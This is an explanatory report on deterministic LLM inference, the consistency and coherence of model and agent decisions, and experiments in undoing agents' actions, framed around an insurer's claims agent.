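Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower at reading prompts. It finished simulated agent sessions, which were mostly generation, 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as that mode. SGLang's deterministic mode, which comes without a proof, was faster than Vosti, as were the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

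### Why the cost figures differ

The published slowdowns from batch-invariant kernels alone vary more than tenfold. The table converts them all to extra time compared with the same software's standard mode.

| Measured by | Set-up | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short responses | 62% |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, 256 requests, two faster attention kernels | 24–46% |
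| Gond and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, eight offline workloads | 32–56% |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, eleven requests at once | 124% |
| Zhao and colleagues | One decoding step, 32 requests | 356% |

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the units. Gond and colleagues report a 24% to 36% loss in throughput, while LMSYS reports 24% to 46% extra time. A server that loses 36% of its throughput takes 56% longer to do the same work, which is more than the largest slowdown LMSYS reports.

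Deterministic inference slows responses more when the server is busy. With 12 requests arriving per second, SGLang's deterministic mode had a median response time of 4.64 seconds, against 2.15 in the standard mode. At 18 requests per second, the times were 10.6 and 2.84 seconds. The kernels were the same at both request rates, but the deterministic server was closer to its limit, so requests queued up. An insurer with spare capacity might hardly notice the delay.

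The slowdown also depends on the size of the calculation and the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab reported a performance loss of about 20% for its matrix-multiplication kernel. Gond and colleagues tested the lab's kernel on a matrix from Llama 3.1 8B and found it up to 63% slower than the standard kernel, which uses features of newer GPUs that the lab's kernel doesn't. In Zhao and colleagues' most extreme case, a batch-invariant multiplication took 36 times as long.

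A new method can also look better because of what it is compared with. CoRun, BlockLock and Vosti all report large gains over vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But SGLang's deterministic mode beat Vosti, which beat vLLM's mode at generating tokens, so vLLM's mode may be a weak baseline. Methods also do worse when rival researchers test them. Qi and colleagues' own version of CoRun took more than three times as long as ordinary batching, whereas Zhao and colleagues' decoding step took 1.7 times as long as the standard one. Both results could be right, because Qi and colleagues timed the whole request, including the prompts, which CoRun processes one at a time.

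LLM-42 and BlockLock let the insurer reduce the overhead by requiring determinism only where it needs it. The insurer needs only a log to see how the agent reached last week's denial, and keeping one adds almost no overhead.

### What the extra time pays for

A deterministic server prevents a problem that is rare for most requests. Qi and colleagues changed the batch shape for 188 requests in which a model had to call a software function, and the call changed in two of them. Such a change matters when the function pays a claim, though it may not when the function looks up the weather.

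Identical outputs have a different benefit in reinforcement learning. A model generates answers and receives rewards for them, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to adjust the weights. Because the two programs add numbers in different orders, they may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, say 0.50 and 0.48. Training then uses answers that, in effect, came from a slightly different model.

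Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. When the lab did not correct for the difference between the two programs' probabilities, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, which scales each token's influence by the ratio of the two probabilities (here 0.96). It also went smoothly when the lab removed the difference by making the two programs agree to the last bit.

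Exact agreement and a correction that needs no special kernels both prevented the collapse. The comparison involved one model and one kind of task, so it doesn't show how often training would collapse elsewhere. It also doesn't show that exact agreement leads to a better model than the correction. Training that relies on exact agreement needs every generated answer to be deterministic, so developers can't save money by making only a few deterministic.

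LMSYS reports two training runs of Qwen3-8B with identical curves. Repeatable training has a clearer advantage when something goes wrong. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that determinism helps researchers find the numerical cause of a sudden jump in the training error, since they can rerun the same steps and reproduce the jump.

### Other machines and later versions

All the guarantees described so far assume that the hardware and software stay the same. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude changes in GPU type, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs sharing a model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that outputs matched bit for bit when the researchers fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and kernel type, and how the model was split across GPUs. Separate machines with the same GPU model agreed, as they did in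 Suzuki's experiment. The insurer's record therefore has to cover all of these settings, not only the type of GPU.

Different types of GPU give different results partly because their special circuits for matrix multiplication round in ways that Nvidia doesn't document and changes between generations. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) avoid these circuits in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Their kernels use only basic instructions whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit, and add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the problem.

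These kernels gave identical bits on three generations of GPU in all seven test calculations, while LayerCast, the method Yuan and colleagues proposed, did so in none. The whole model also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast with the new kernels as with LayerCast. But the kernels cover only the model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, and not attention, so Cooper and colleagues can't guarantee identical answers from the whole model.

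In the same experiments, one model's standard prompt included the date, so when tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to produce different outputs on different GPUs.

Engineers have made partial progress on other changes. Zhao and colleagues describe kernels that add numbers in the same tree-shaped order regardless of how many GPUs share the model. For changes in number format, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction that makes matching outputs more likely but does not guarantee them. It adds less than 4% to response time for small batches.

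Adding integers (whole numbers) requires no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the available space. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical scores from the same model on ARM and x86-64, two quite different families of processor. However, converting a model to integers changes it slightly. In one test, the converted model's preferred token matched the original's at 509 of 512 positions. An insurer that switched to such a model could repeat its new decisions on either kind of processor, but might not be able to reproduce its earlier ones.

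## Experiments on how consistently models and agents decide

If a server repeats its arithmetic exactly, the claims agent will give the same answer to exactly the same file. But it may still decide differently when a policyholder words the claim another way, or after the provider changes the model. Researchers have therefore measured how consistently models and agents decide, and their results depend heavily on what they count as agreement.

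### Scoring repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by running each task five times and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 0.36 if four of its five runs succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so a high score doesn't mean the agent is right.

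Using only five runs also raises the scores. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and its score averages 0.2. A model that scores 0.2 may therefore be no more consistent than chance.

An insurer that needs its agent to be right every time should look at a different figure. Khatchadourian sets out two that are easy to confuse. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

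$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each run independently has a 0.9 chance of success, then over eight runs pass@k is almost exactly 1, while pass^k is only 0.43. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight attempts and keep one that passes the tests. The insurer needs pass^k, because it sends whatever letter the agent writes. At that success rate, an agent that handles eight claims a day will make at least one mistake on more than half of its days.

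Trajectory consistency compares the steps an agent takes in different runs. Rabanser and colleagues give it two scores, one for how often each type of action occurs and one for the order of the actions. For example, one run might read the claim, search the policy and write the letter, while another searches the policy first. The frequencies match, so the first score is 1. Turning one order into the other means replacing two of the three steps, so the second score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

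For robustness to rewording, they divide an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. This ratio can miss inconsistency that a policyholder would complain about. If the agent gets 80 of 100 claims right in one wording and a different set of 80 right in another, it scores 1 even though up to 40 of its verdicts have changed.

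### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent serves simulated customers, for example by changing bookings or issuing refunds. The team left out the benchmark's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, which left mostly numerical variation, but ran reasoning models at their default settings.

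Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. This score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar types of action but varied the order more. Most models lost little accuracy when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data, but some did worse when an instruction was reworded.

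Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The formula for outcome consistency may also partly explain the result, because a weak model that fails a hard task every time scores 1 on it, while a stronger model that sometimes solves it scores lower.

The formula also implies that very accurate agents must be consistent. An agent with an overall success rate *a* above one half has an average outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². Consistency can be anywhere from 0.16 to 1 at 70% accuracy, but must be at least 0.96 at 99%. If models keep getting more accurate on these tasks, they will eventually have to become more consistent on them too, whatever the trend so far.

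The study used one agent design per benchmark. It included only 26 τ-bench tasks, so a single task that drops from five successes to three lowers the average by almost 0.04. Readers found an error in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

### Same decision, different route

Khatchadourian's replay study shows how much measured consistency depends on what one compares. It covers 2,957 recorded runs on two invented financial tasks. In one, the agent investigates a suspicious transaction and decides whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. In the other, it repairs, quarantines or escalates a faulty data record. The table gives the share of cases on which every run agreed, for some of the 12 combinations of model and task.

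| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data records | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, data records | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the data records, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated itself in 84%, 56% or 26% of cases, depending on the measure. The 56% figure, for using the same set of tools, should probably concern the insurer most. Looking things up in a different order may be harmless, but using a different set of tools can mean that the agent opened the plumber's report in one run and not in another.

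An agent can also call the same tools in the same order every time and still change its decision, as GPT-OSS 20B did on three of the transaction cases. The logs contain only the tools' names, so the agent might even have looked up different customers in runs where the tool sequences match.

Some of the agreement on decisions may be spurious. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in "investigate" for transactions or "quarantine" for data records, and the logs don't record where this happened. A model that produced three unreadable answers would therefore count as agreeing with itself. The number of runs also differs between models. Agreeing across eight runs is harder than agreeing across three, so the table understates Qwen's lead over the Claude models. Another model, Granite 3.3, scored 100% on every measure for transactions without using any tools.

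### How much people vary

An insurer considering an agent for claims should compare it with its adjusters, who aren't perfectly consistent. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a noise audit in which several professionals at an insurance company independently judged the same cases. Executives had expected any two people's figures to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average for underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% for claims adjusters. On the burst-pipe claim, a 43% difference would mean one adjuster allowing $3,300 and another $5,100.

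This doesn't show that models are more consistent than people, because the audit compared amounts set by different people, while the experiments on models mostly compare repeated verdicts from the same model. The insurer could make a fair comparison at little cost by giving the same 50 files to ten adjusters and to the agent ten times, then giving some of the files to the same adjusters again a few months later.

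Having one model decide every claim does remove the differences between adjusters, but any consistent error then affects every similar claim.

### Contradictions between answers

Repeatedly asking an agent the same question can't show whether its answers to different questions contradict each other. Suppose the claims agent puts the probability that the pipe burst suddenly at 0.7 and, in a separate conversation, the probability that it didn't at 0.4. If the agent were willing to bet at those odds, somebody could sell it one ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the pipe burst suddenly and another for $0.40 that pays $1 if it didn't. The agent would pay $1.10 and get back $1 whatever had happened, losing $0.10.

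A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. A set of probabilities is coherent if it fits some consistent view of all the possible outcomes. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Researchers can therefore test for coherence without knowing what happened to the pipe.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, all now old, against ten logical rules. For example, a question and its paraphrase should get the same probability, and if one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. A set of answers failed if betting against them would guarantee at least as much profit as betting against a forecaster who gives two rival parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election. The burst-pipe answers would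 narrowly fail. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite and 56% of those on paraphrases. Each question went to the model separately, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these failures.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found incoherence in models' probability estimates, very little of which is explained by randomness. They asked models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges. The model they studied most closely, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging the five answers removed little of the incoherence. In one particularly bad case, the model gave 0.40 for a moderate fall, 0.38 for a moderate rise, and 0.82 for one or the other.

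GPT-OSS-120B was still the most coherent of the 15 models tested, with a guaranteed profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked, compared with 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. (The burst-pipe bets would yield 5 cents on this scale, because they stake two dollars in all.) Irrelevant remarks, such as that the person asking had a phone battery at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Suggesting a procedure for making the forecast also increased incoherence.

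The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges in a single request. They tested this only on stock returns, but an insurer could do the same for a single claim by asking the agent about the burst, the gradual leak and the exclusion together. This helps less when two neighbours' claims arrive in separate conversations.

On the whole, more coherent models also forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy, although some of the models may have seen the real stock prices in training. Paleka and colleagues found correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 on two sets of questions when they combined all ten rules. But better models tend to do better at everything, and errors on a general-knowledge exam predicted forecasting accuracy almost as well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Individual rules also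 differed a lot in how well they predicted accuracy. One about conditional probabilities reached correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, while the rule about an event and its opposite gave 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model more coherent improves its forecasts. They asked gpt-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to fit a chosen consistency rule. The adjusted forecasts broke that rule less often, but they weren't reliably more accurate and didn't reliably do better on other rules. A forecaster can satisfy several of the rules by answering 50% to everything. An overconfident model can also look coherent, because assigning 100% probability to one absurd outcome involves no contradiction. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that larger models may seem more coherent partly because their answers are more extreme, which a betting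 measure can't detect.

### Stable and wrong

When an agent repeats a particular denial ten times, the insurer can't learn from comparisons of whole models whether the repetition is a reason to trust it. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) tested whether repeated answers can be trusted by giving three models a table of gene statistics and asking each of them ten times to pick 20 borderline cases. A standard statistics program supplied the reference list. Riasat compared lists by dividing the number of genes on both by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share five genes score 5/35, or 0.14. The last column comes from a similar task that she worded in two ways.

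| Model | Agreement among ten runs | Match with the reference | Match between two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

All three models repeated their lists perfectly, but only one list was right. Robustness to rewording was no better at indicating correctness. Gemini, which had matched the reference, changed nearly its whole list between the two wordings, while Claude, which had matched none of it, changed nothing. Some change may have been reasonable, because one wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. On another task, Claude listed 20 genes per run that weren't in the table, and the invented names recurred from run to run. The experiment used only one dataset, but that is enough to show that a model can repeat an answer perfectly and still be entirely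 wrong.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found the same problem in decisions that look more like an insurer's. They gave models rules containing requirements whose exceptions have their own exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected applicants in seven of 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews. They ran each of those seven cases ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times.

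From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that the model had less than a 4.2% chance of getting such a case right on any run. That figure assumes the seven cases are equally hard. For any single case, ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Still, an insurer that ran each case ten times and looked for disagreement would have found none.

Simpson and colleagues found that a clearer prompt, which told the model to consider each exemption separately, lowered its accuracy from 90% to 65%. The model wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20. The cases it got wrong also now varied somewhat between runs.

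Disagreement between runs is much stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If two runs reach opposite verdicts on a claim with one right answer, one of them must be wrong. Two runs that differ on 10% of such claims therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%. Agreement is some evidence of correctness, since taking the majority answer from several sampled solutions improves results on mathematics problems, but runs also agree when the model makes the same error every time. The insurer should send claims on which runs disagree to an adjuster, who should also check a random sample of the unanimous ones.

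### The same model name a month later

In April 2026, Simpson and colleagues repeated their test with the same prompt and model names. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, up from 61, so at least six verdicts had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 60 of them right, down from 62. GPT-5.4 got all 58 construction insurance cases right, up from 56.

Most of these changes were improvements, but they still meant treating similar cases differently. An applicant rejected in March could have been accepted in April on identical facts. The insurer can't refuse every improvement, but it can run a fixed set of test claims each month and reopen similar old denials when a verdict changes, which is another reason to make denials reversible.

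Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to silent updates. But they could only observe the models from outside, and a change in how the provider runs a model can also alter its answers. Errors in their tests could also explain the changes. They had already corrected one result because their software cut off some models' answers, and they withdrew another that they couldn't reproduce.

Their company, Aethis, is also deploying an alternative, in which a language model helps write the rules as code and an ordinary program then applies them. That program got every case right in both months. Its score shows that it faithfully applies the rules as its developers understood them, but not that their understanding is correct. Still, its verdicts won't change when a provider updates a model, and anyone can inspect the rules before they affect a claim.

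### Whether fixed outputs hide rare dangers

So far, variation has been a fault to reduce. Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that suppressing it makes models look safer than they are. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability *q*. If somebody asks *k* times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$r_k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

If *q*, the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, is 1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 attempts is about 15%. A tester who looks only at the most probable output will usually see a safe answer and may record the risk as zero. In one of the paper's examples, the most probable output was safe, but three of 16 sampled answers were harmful.

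Joshi and colleagues compared models' outputs at temperature 0 with eight randomly sampled outputs, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the temperature 0 output was harmful on 6% of prompts, while at least one of the eight samples was harmful on 32%. For a small DeepSeek model, the figures were 3% and 28%. Testing at temperature 0 missed the largest share of risk in the models that looked safest under that test. The caption to these results includes the phrase "in our simulations", so it is unclear how far they are measurements of real models.

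Even taken at face value, the figures compare one attempt with eight. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 32% chance of harm in eight draws would mean about 4.7% per draw, which is lower than the 6% for the fixed output. If the risk were concentrated in a few prompts, the average per draw would be higher. The comparison therefore shows that testers should draw many times, but it doesn't show whether a user who asks once is safer with a fixed output or a random one.

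The argument also conflates determinism with temperature 0. On a server with batch invariance, a tester can keep random sampling on, try 1,000 different seeds, and reproduce any harmful answer exactly from its seed. Looking at only one output per prompt hides the danger, and a tester can make that mistake with or without a deterministic server.

This suggests a reply to Joshi and colleagues, which is that developers can sample widely in testing and then fix the outputs in deployment. Joshi and colleagues partly support this themselves. They accept determinism for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for audits that need an exact replay, and they recommend treating how a model serves users separately from how people evaluate it.

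Turning sampling off to fix a model's output works well for a short list of known prompts, but every claim file an insurer receives is new. Each file then gets one fixed answer, and for some files that answer will be the rare bad one. Testing can only estimate how often this happens. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that occurs once in 10,000 draws, a tester needs about 30,000 draws on that prompt, and must start again with each new model version. Customers also can't turn sampling off on some of the strongest hosted models.

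Fixed outputs also make any weakness easier to exploit. Joshi and colleagues point out that an attack that works once on a deterministic model will work every time. A policyholder who discovers that writing "burst" gets a claim approved and writing "gave way" gets it denied can tell others.

The reply also doesn't settle which output to fix. Suppose the agent would deny a claim in 60 of 100 runs and approve it in the other 40. If the insurer fixes the more common verdict, the policyholder is certain to be denied and can't tell from the letter how close the decision was. The insurer could refer such claims to an adjuster, but to find them it would have to run the agent several times on every live claim, which fixing the outputs was meant to make unnecessary.

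## Experiments in undoing what an agent has done

Even if the claims agent decides consistently, some of its denials will be wrong, and the insurer will have to undo them. Researchers have worked on this much less than on helping agents remember. Out of 435 works, *Always-On Agents* counted 269 that deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any form of rollback. Those 27 cover several kinds of rollback, and even fewer works deal with the hardest kind, which is undoing an outside effect such as a payment.

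The count is rough, since a second coder independently labelled 236 of the works and at least one coder marked 19 as offering rollback, but both agreed on only 11. Even three times 27 would be far fewer than 269. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The survey covers work up to June 2026. Several newer experiments do measure success, but nearly all took place in test environments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), which reviews rollback along with other reliability practices, found only one study of agent applications in production.

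### Repairs that may not make things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a team of agents that repairs failures in cloud services without human help. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, and a third changes the system to fix it. An undo agent reverses the changes if they make things worse. The system scores the severity of a failure as

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

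where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*'s are weights. A total outage has infinite severity.

Before a repair, the system records its current state and severity. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterwards, the system keeps the changes. In one of the paper's examples, the agent shuts down a service, patches it and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 22 but ends at 11, so the system keeps the patch. In another, the patch is faulty and severity rises to 30, so the undo agent restores the earlier state and severity returns to 15.

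The undo agent works from a stack, always taking the newest entry first. Each entry holds a command and the earlier state of whatever the command changed. Restoring that state takes no judgement, because modern cloud platforms bring a service to whatever state an operator specifies. The system rejects commands it couldn't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

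Chen and colleagues prove that under these rules, severity between repairs never exceeds its initial level. Each repair either leaves severity no higher or ends with a return to the earlier state, so severity stays within that limit after any number of repairs. The proof is short because it assumes the hardest part, that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. It also assumes that only the agents change the system, but in a live cloud more machines can fail while an agent is reading the logs. The proof doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In the example with the faulty patch, severity would have been 30 for a while, and undoing the patch wouldn't recover the orders customers had been unable to place.

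The system's success rate on two cloud-repair benchmarks was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. The tests used GPT-4o and other models that are now old. Chen and colleagues credit the undo mechanism, which lets an agent try a repair, undo it and try another. But the competing systems differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from undo. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when an application keeps its own state or deals with outside systems.

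### Restoring an agent's memory and files together

An agent that backs out of a mistake may also need to forget the reasoning that led to it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's working memory and files to the same moment, using a checkpoint of both saved each time the agent calls its model. An agent that gets stuck can list earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the conversation and files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. It takes the earlier steps from a log, so it doesn't run their commands again.

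Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program checked the requirements in order and described the first one it didn't meet. A run failed when the agent missed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
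|---|---|---|
| Keep repairing from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Keep repairing, while a second model blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. When it continued from that point, it couldn't recreate the damaged files. Starting over restored them but lost the library repairs, and 26 new attempts all failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, went back to just before it ran the program, and finished the task with the repairs intact.

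Zhuang and colleagues also switched off parts of the system, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the agent's memory | 65.9% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than never rewinding (62.2%). Rewinding an agent's memory but not its files leaves it with a memory that no longer matches those files. The note probably matters because the researchers had set the temperature to 0, so an agent without new information would tend to repeat its mistake.

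The advantage was smaller on a benchmark that the team hadn't built. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent completed 74 of 89 tasks with rewinding, 70 by continuing and 63 by starting over. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and continued each from identical copies of its final state. Rewinding rescued 15, and further repair rescued four. None of these experiments limited time, steps or tokens, so the success rates don't show how much extra work the rewinds took.

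The agents also had a program that reliably alerted them when something was wrong, which the claims agent wouldn't have. Without one, an agent may not notice its mistake and so has no reason to rewind. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. Agents responded to some problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but none of those responses fully removed the error.

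AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder. It can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service, and within the folder it doesn't restore empty subfolders or most file permissions. If the folder is a Git repository, which stores successive versions of files, AgentRewind restores the files but leaves the agent's commits (the versions it recorded) in the history.

### Faster snapshots

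Undoing an agent's actions can require restoring running programs as well as files, because a program such as a database server may hold recent changes in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent) that saves and restores both files and running programs in milliseconds.

The system is faster because it saves only what has changed, and an agent's surroundings usually differ little from one step to the next. Suppose a sandbox takes up 2 gigabytes and each step changes 5 megabytes. A hundred full copies would need 200 gigabytes, while one full copy and a hundred sets of changes would need 2.5 gigabytes. The system stores files in layers, with each set of changes on top of the older ones, so it can roll back by switching layers instead of copying everything. It also saves the memory of processes and creates new copies of them from a template that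 is already running.

The developers designed this for methods that roll back constantly, such as tree search, in which an agent tries several next steps from the same point and keeps the most promising. An insurer that rarely rewinds its claims agent would gain less from the speed. Faster snapshots also can't undo anything that slow ones can't. For example, neither can recall a letter that has left the sandbox, because the letter isn't in any of the sandbox's layers.

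### Changes on somebody else's server

The insurer can't restore its bank's records from a snapshot. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) instead applies compensating actions, as in a saga, to plans that several agents carry out together. But an agent needs an accurate record of what has happened to compensate correctly, and if a confirmation is lost, it can't determine whether the bank has paid.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover when a remote service makes a change but its confirmation never arrives. It used 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, wiring money and changing the structure of a database. The researchers paired each run containing this fault with a fault-free run using the same seed, which let them separate failures of recovery from an inability to do the task. The main experiment used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and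 Llama 3.2 3B, in 2,880 pairs of runs.

Without a fault, the agents completed 83.5% of the runs. Where the fault-free twin had succeeded, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. To count as recovered, a run had to finish the task with no missing or duplicate changes. The results for three methods were:

| Method | Recovered | Made a duplicate change |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | 42.8% | 53.3% |
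| Try again with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Keep a local log of changes | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The local log hardly helped because it recorded what the agent had sent but not whether the service had acted on it. Sah and colleagues also gave this method no way to query the service or reverse a change, so it mostly retried.

Whether keys helped depended on the service. Three of the 12 services check keys, and on those the agents always recovered and never made a duplicate change. Three others prevented duplicates by their ordinary design; the database, for instance, rejected a repeated structural change. The other six had no such protection, and on five of them every run with a key produced a duplicate, just as runs without one did. Because results varied so much between services, the overall gain of 10.7 points wasn't statistically significant. An insurer would learn more from asking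 which of its partners' systems check keys than from comparing average recovery rates.

The results also depended on when the fault occurred. When it came before the remote service had changed anything, the methods did about equally well and caused no duplicates. When it interrupted a multi-part change, the performance of all three methods fell sharply on the tasks tested. Commercial models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, also recovered from faults much less often than they succeeded without them. Even a more capable model can't tell whether a bank has made a payment unless it has some way to check.

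None of the three methods could carry out a compensating action, such as a refund or cancellation, and the experiments didn't include faults during compensation. The results therefore don't show how often such an action by an agent would succeed.

### When a colleague has edited the file since

Agents in tests of rollback usually work alone, but the insurer's adjusters and clerks use the same files as the claims agent. AgentRewind returns a folder to an earlier state by reversing later changes and deleting files added since. In a shared folder, it would also reverse a colleague's changes and delete their new files.

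Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The simplest restores a saved copy of the whole file. A more cautious method does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. It removes the agent's change and keeps any changes a colleague has made since. If both changed the same line, it leaves the file as it is for a person to resolve.

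| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Original restored | Colleague's edit erased | Colleague's edit erased |
| Restore only if unchanged | Original restored | File left alone | File left alone |
| Three-way merge | Original restored | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept | File left alone |

Each result was the same for all four test files, which differed in their characters and line endings. In further trials, the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it didn't apply the agent's edit.

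If *s* is the original file, *a* the agent's edit and *b* the colleague's later edit, the file is now *b*(*a*(*s*)). Restoring the whole file gives *s*, but the insurer wants *b*(*s*). A good undo therefore has to remove the mistake and keep later legitimate work. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz set much the same standard for compensation in databases.

Checking an undo by whether the system looks as it did before the mistake can pass a bad undo or fail a good one. In one trial with a SQLite database, the agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table. The database matched its original state, but the new row was lost. In another trial, the agent changed one row and somebody later changed a different one. The undo step checked that the agent's row still held the agent's value, then restored the old value. The database correctly differed from its original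 state because the other person's change was still there.

An undo can also fail both tests. The usual way to undo the latest commit in Git is to move the branch (a line of successive versions) back by one commit. When a colleague had committed something after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's, although the colleague's file was still on disk. A check that stopped the undo if the latest commit was no longer the agent's prevented this.

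Stopping protects the colleague's work but leaves the mistake uncorrected. If the mistake is a wrongly denied claim, the policyholder keeps waiting for her money until somebody resolves the conflict. The insurer therefore needs a person to receive these cases and a deadline for resolving them.

A merge that keeps every later edit can still go wrong, because it compares lines of text and not their meaning. Suppose the agent wrongly writes that the leak was gradual, and an adjuster relies on this when she adds, in another paragraph, that nobody needs to inspect the pipe. A three-way merge would remove the agent's sentence and keep the adjuster's.

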